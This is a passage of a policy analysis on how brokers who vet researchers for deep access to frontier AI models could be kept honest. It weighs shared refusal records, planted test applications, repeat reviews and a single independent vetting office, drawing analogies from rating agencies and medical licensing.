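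A register, like the SEC's recognition of rating agencies, shows who may do the work but not how well they do it. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, recommends that the bodies overseeing AI assessors also arrange peer reviews, handle complaints from whistleblowers and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. With these measures, a register would also help clients and the public see which members had done poor work.

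### A shared record of applications and refusals

A licence limits how lenient any one broker can be, but a researcher can still try several brokers until one makes a mistake. A shared record would let every broker, as well as developers, see when a researcher had applied to other brokers and what those brokers had decided.

A broker can learn a great deal about an applicant from the number of earlier refusals. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 applicants are unsuitable, and each broker approves 5% of unsuitable applicants and refuses 20% of suitable ones. The table shows how likely an approved researcher is to be unsuitable.

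| Refusals before the approval | Chance that the approved researcher is unsuitable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 39% |

A record of refusals would let a developer distinguish between these researchers, whom it would otherwise treat alike. It could give a researcher with three refusals only shallow access, or ask for a second approval. The record would discourage shopping much as visible rating requests do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

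Real brokers would often make the same mistakes, so later refusals would add less information than the table suggests.

The same figures show why a blacklist is dangerous. The first broker refuses 19 of the 20 unsuitable applicants but also 196 suitable ones, so more than nine in ten of the people on the record after one refusal are suitable. If every other broker copied the first decision, all 196 would be shut out, whereas three independent reviews would leave only about eight of them without access.

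Brokers could avoid copying each other by making a provisional decision before they open the record of earlier refusals. After reading it, they would either confirm their decision or change it, with a written reason. Inspectors could later compare the two decisions to see whether a broker was ignoring useful evidence by never switching, or adding nothing by always switching to match the others.

The record also needs to include withdrawn applications. Otherwise, a researcher who expects a refusal can withdraw before it is recorded. Researchers could still ask a broker informally about their chances before applying, which resembles the unofficial advice that Skreta and Veldkamp thought would undermine disclosure of preliminary ratings.

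The United States has run a comparable system for doctors since 1990. Hospitals must tell the National Practitioner Data Bank about serious restrictions on a doctor's right to practise there, and must check it before they let a new doctor treat patients. Congress wanted to stop incompetent doctors from moving to another state without anyone there learning of their past. But hospitals usually have to report a restriction only if it lasts more than 30 days, so a hospital that wants to avoid a dispute has a reason to impose a shorter one. Similarly, a broker might persuade an applicant to withdraw instead of issuing a refusal.

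Sharing refusals poses a serious risk to privacy, because an application might reveal an unpublished idea, a planned criticism of a developer or a researcher's immigration status. The shared record doesn't need these details. It could hold only a confirmed identity, the date, the depth of access requested and one of a few standard reasons, such as "could not confirm employer" or "inadequate security plan". Researchers should be able to see their entries and reply to them, and old refusals should expire. A broker that corrects a mistake should have to notify everyone who saw the original entry.

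DNA suppliers' promises of confidentiality would hinder such a record, but academic researchers may object to it less, particularly if it also saves them from proving their identity five times.

### What the rating agencies' data rule achieved

Since 2010, SEC Rule 17g-5 has required issuers of mortgage securities and similar bonds to make the data they give a hired rating agency available to other recognised agencies through a password-protected website. A competitor can then publish an unsolicited rating, one the issuer didn't request. The aim was to make inflated ratings easier to expose.

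Agencies seem to have published very few unsolicited ratings under this rule, understandably, since they would be working unpaid and might annoy issuers they hoped to work for later. An agency that accesses the data for ten or more bonds in a year must rate at least a tenth of them. This discourages agencies from collecting data without using it, but adds to the cost of taking part.

The rule makes the data behind a rating available, but not the opinions of agencies the issuer decided not to hire, so a disappointing preliminary rating can stay hidden. A record of refusals would give brokers the opinions too, and a broker could read an opinion in a minute instead of repeating the whole analysis.

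The weak response to Rule 17g-5 suggests that brokers probably won't examine a competitor's files for free. If bad approvals can't be found any other way, a funder would have to pay for the work.

### Repeat reviews and invented applicants

Reviewers could repeat a random sample of a broker's decisions, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, but they would be much better at finding some mistakes than others.

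Suppose a broker handles 250 applications a year, 2% of them from unsuitable people, and reviewers repeat 50 of its decisions. A careless broker that wrongly approves 20% of unsuitable applicants makes about one such mistake a year. Even reviewers who never err would have only an 18% chance of finding one in their sample. For a careful broker that wrongly approves 5% of unsuitable applicants, the chance is 5%. A sample with no wrongful approvals is therefore weak evidence that a broker keeps unsuitable people out.

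The reviewers would learn far more about unfair refusals, because about 49 of the 50 applicants in the sample are suitable. A broker that wrongly refuses 20% of those will have turned away about ten, while one that wrongly refuses 5% will have turned away two or three. Repeat reviews are therefore a good way to catch a broker that refuses a developer's critics, which nobody would otherwise notice.

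Planted applications are a better test for wrong approvals. A testing office invents applicants a broker should refuse, such as someone with a false employer or a plan that makes no scientific sense. Suppose it sends each broker 40 of these a year and investigates any broker that approves five or more. It would catch 92% of careless brokers and wrongly investigate about 5% of careful ones. The office would cancel each approval before the developer gave anyone access to the model.

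Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, did something like this in 2007. They set up a fake company and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave them one within a month without visiting the company. Maryland's regulator, which issues its own licences, said it would inspect the premises first, so the investigators withdrew that application. Ordinary records would not have revealed this difference, because both regulators could point to applications they had processed properly.

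Invented AI researchers would be harder to pass off as real. Few people study the internal activity of frontier models, and a reviewer can look up an applicant's papers or ask a colleague about the applicant. The testing office could recruit real researchers who agree to submit a flawed application under their own names. But 40 tests a year would add 16% to the workload of a broker with 250 real applicants, and its staff might learn to recognise the tests.

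The office could also test for bias against critics by sending pairs of applications that differ only in the planned study. One study might look for flaws that would embarrass a developer, and the other for something that would not. Economists use similar pairs of job applications to test employers for discrimination. If a broker refused 20% of the uncritical studies and 40% of the critical ones, 100 applications of each kind would probably reveal the difference. That is too many to send one small broker in a year, but the office could combine results from several years.

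### Publishing results and tracing incidents

Inspectors could publish each broker's test results, which would help careful brokers stand out. But small samples would make a detailed ranking misleading. If two brokers both wrongly approve 5% of unsuitable applicants, one might by chance approve none of 40 planted applicants while the other approves four. A pass or fail result based on several years of tests would be fairer.

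Any published score should cover wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. If it covered only wrong approvals, a broker could get a perfect score by refusing everyone.

The testing office could give exact scores only to developers and funders, and publish a broker's failure only after suspending the broker or confirming that it has fixed the problem. This would help keep unsuitable applicants from using the results to find lax brokers.

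Real incidents also test brokers, as long as every login records which broker approved the user. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, which include unauthorised access to a model's weights. Most of these incidents would not involve an outside researcher, but when one did, the report could name the broker that approved the researcher and any broker that had refused them.

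Investigators would have to allow for the kind of work each broker does. One that handles only applications to copy models will have serious incidents more often than one that arranges simple queries, even if it is more careful. Serious incidents would also be rare, so tracing them is a slow way to compare brokers.

### One vetting decision and several service providers

An access broker can both vet researchers and provide ordinary services such as computers, engineering help or a research programme. These roles would be better separated, because competition for clients can distort the judgement that vetting requires but may well improve the ordinary services.

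A broker that vets applicants for its own research programme can have a conflict of interest. If it has ten places to fill, it has a reason to approve ten applicants even if fewer qualify. For similar reasons, US law has barred audit firms since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that separate organisations build an AI model, test it and set the standard.

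For research access, one independent office could do all the vetting. It would give each approved researcher a pass stating how deep their access could go and when it expired. The researcher could take the pass to any of several organisations offering secure computers, technical support or grants. These organisations would compete on price, speed and quality, but could not approve anyone the vetting office had refused.

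Anthropic already uses a single portal to handle approvals for customers of three cloud companies, which keeps approval separate from service. An independent office could go further by covering several developers, so that a researcher it refused could not get a comparable model by applying elsewhere. This would work only if the developers agreed to accept no other passes for deep access.

Separation protects vetting better than it protects security. A provider could still attract researchers by letting them export files or by ignoring suspicious queries. The vetting office would need to set minimum security requirements for every provider and also test whether providers meet them. For example, an approved tester could try to copy a marked file out of the workspace and see whether the provider noticed.

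The main drawback is that one office's mistakes would affect everyone. If it distrusted researchers without a university post, they would have nowhere else to apply. A developer or government that wanted to silence a critic would need to influence only one organisation. The office might also become slow, since researchers couldn't leave for a quicker one.

An appeals panel can deal with some of this. Its members should have had no part in the original decision, and the people who appoint the vetting office's managers should not also appoint the panel. The panel would need the power to overturn refusals and should publish how many it overturned and why. If it kept overturning refusals of independent researchers, outsiders could see that the office's rule was wrong.

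Appeals also need to be quick. Suppose a developer replaces a model after 26 weeks. If vetting takes six weeks and an appeal takes eight, a researcher who wins the appeal has only 12 weeks left to study the model. A two-week limit on appeals would leave 18 weeks.

Applicants don't appeal approvals they should not have received, so even a single vetting office would still need planted applications to catch wrongful approvals. Its budget would also need to come from a source that did not reward it for approving or refusing people.

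The remedies differ in how well they deal with shopping and catering.

| Remedy | Effect on shopping | Effect on catering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences with minimum standards | Small: removes the most lenient choices | Large if the government can measure quality | Bad work may stay hidden until a disaster |
| Shared record of applications and refusals | Large | Small: reveals brokers that often approve people whom others refused | One broker's mistake can become a ban |
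| Sharing the data behind a decision | Small | Small | Other certifiers have little reason to use it |
| Repeat reviews of a random sample | Small | Large for unfair refusals, small for reckless approvals | Unsuitable applicants are rare, so few appear in the sample |
| Planted applications | Small | Large | Brokers may learn to recognise them |
| Published test results | May make it worse by revealing lax brokers | Moderate | Small samples make rankings unreliable |
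| Tracing incidents to a broker | None | Moderate | Serious incidents are rare and may come to light late |
| One vetting decision with competing services | Large for vetting, none for security without common rules | Large, because researchers cannot take their application elsewhere | One mistaken or captured office affects everyone |
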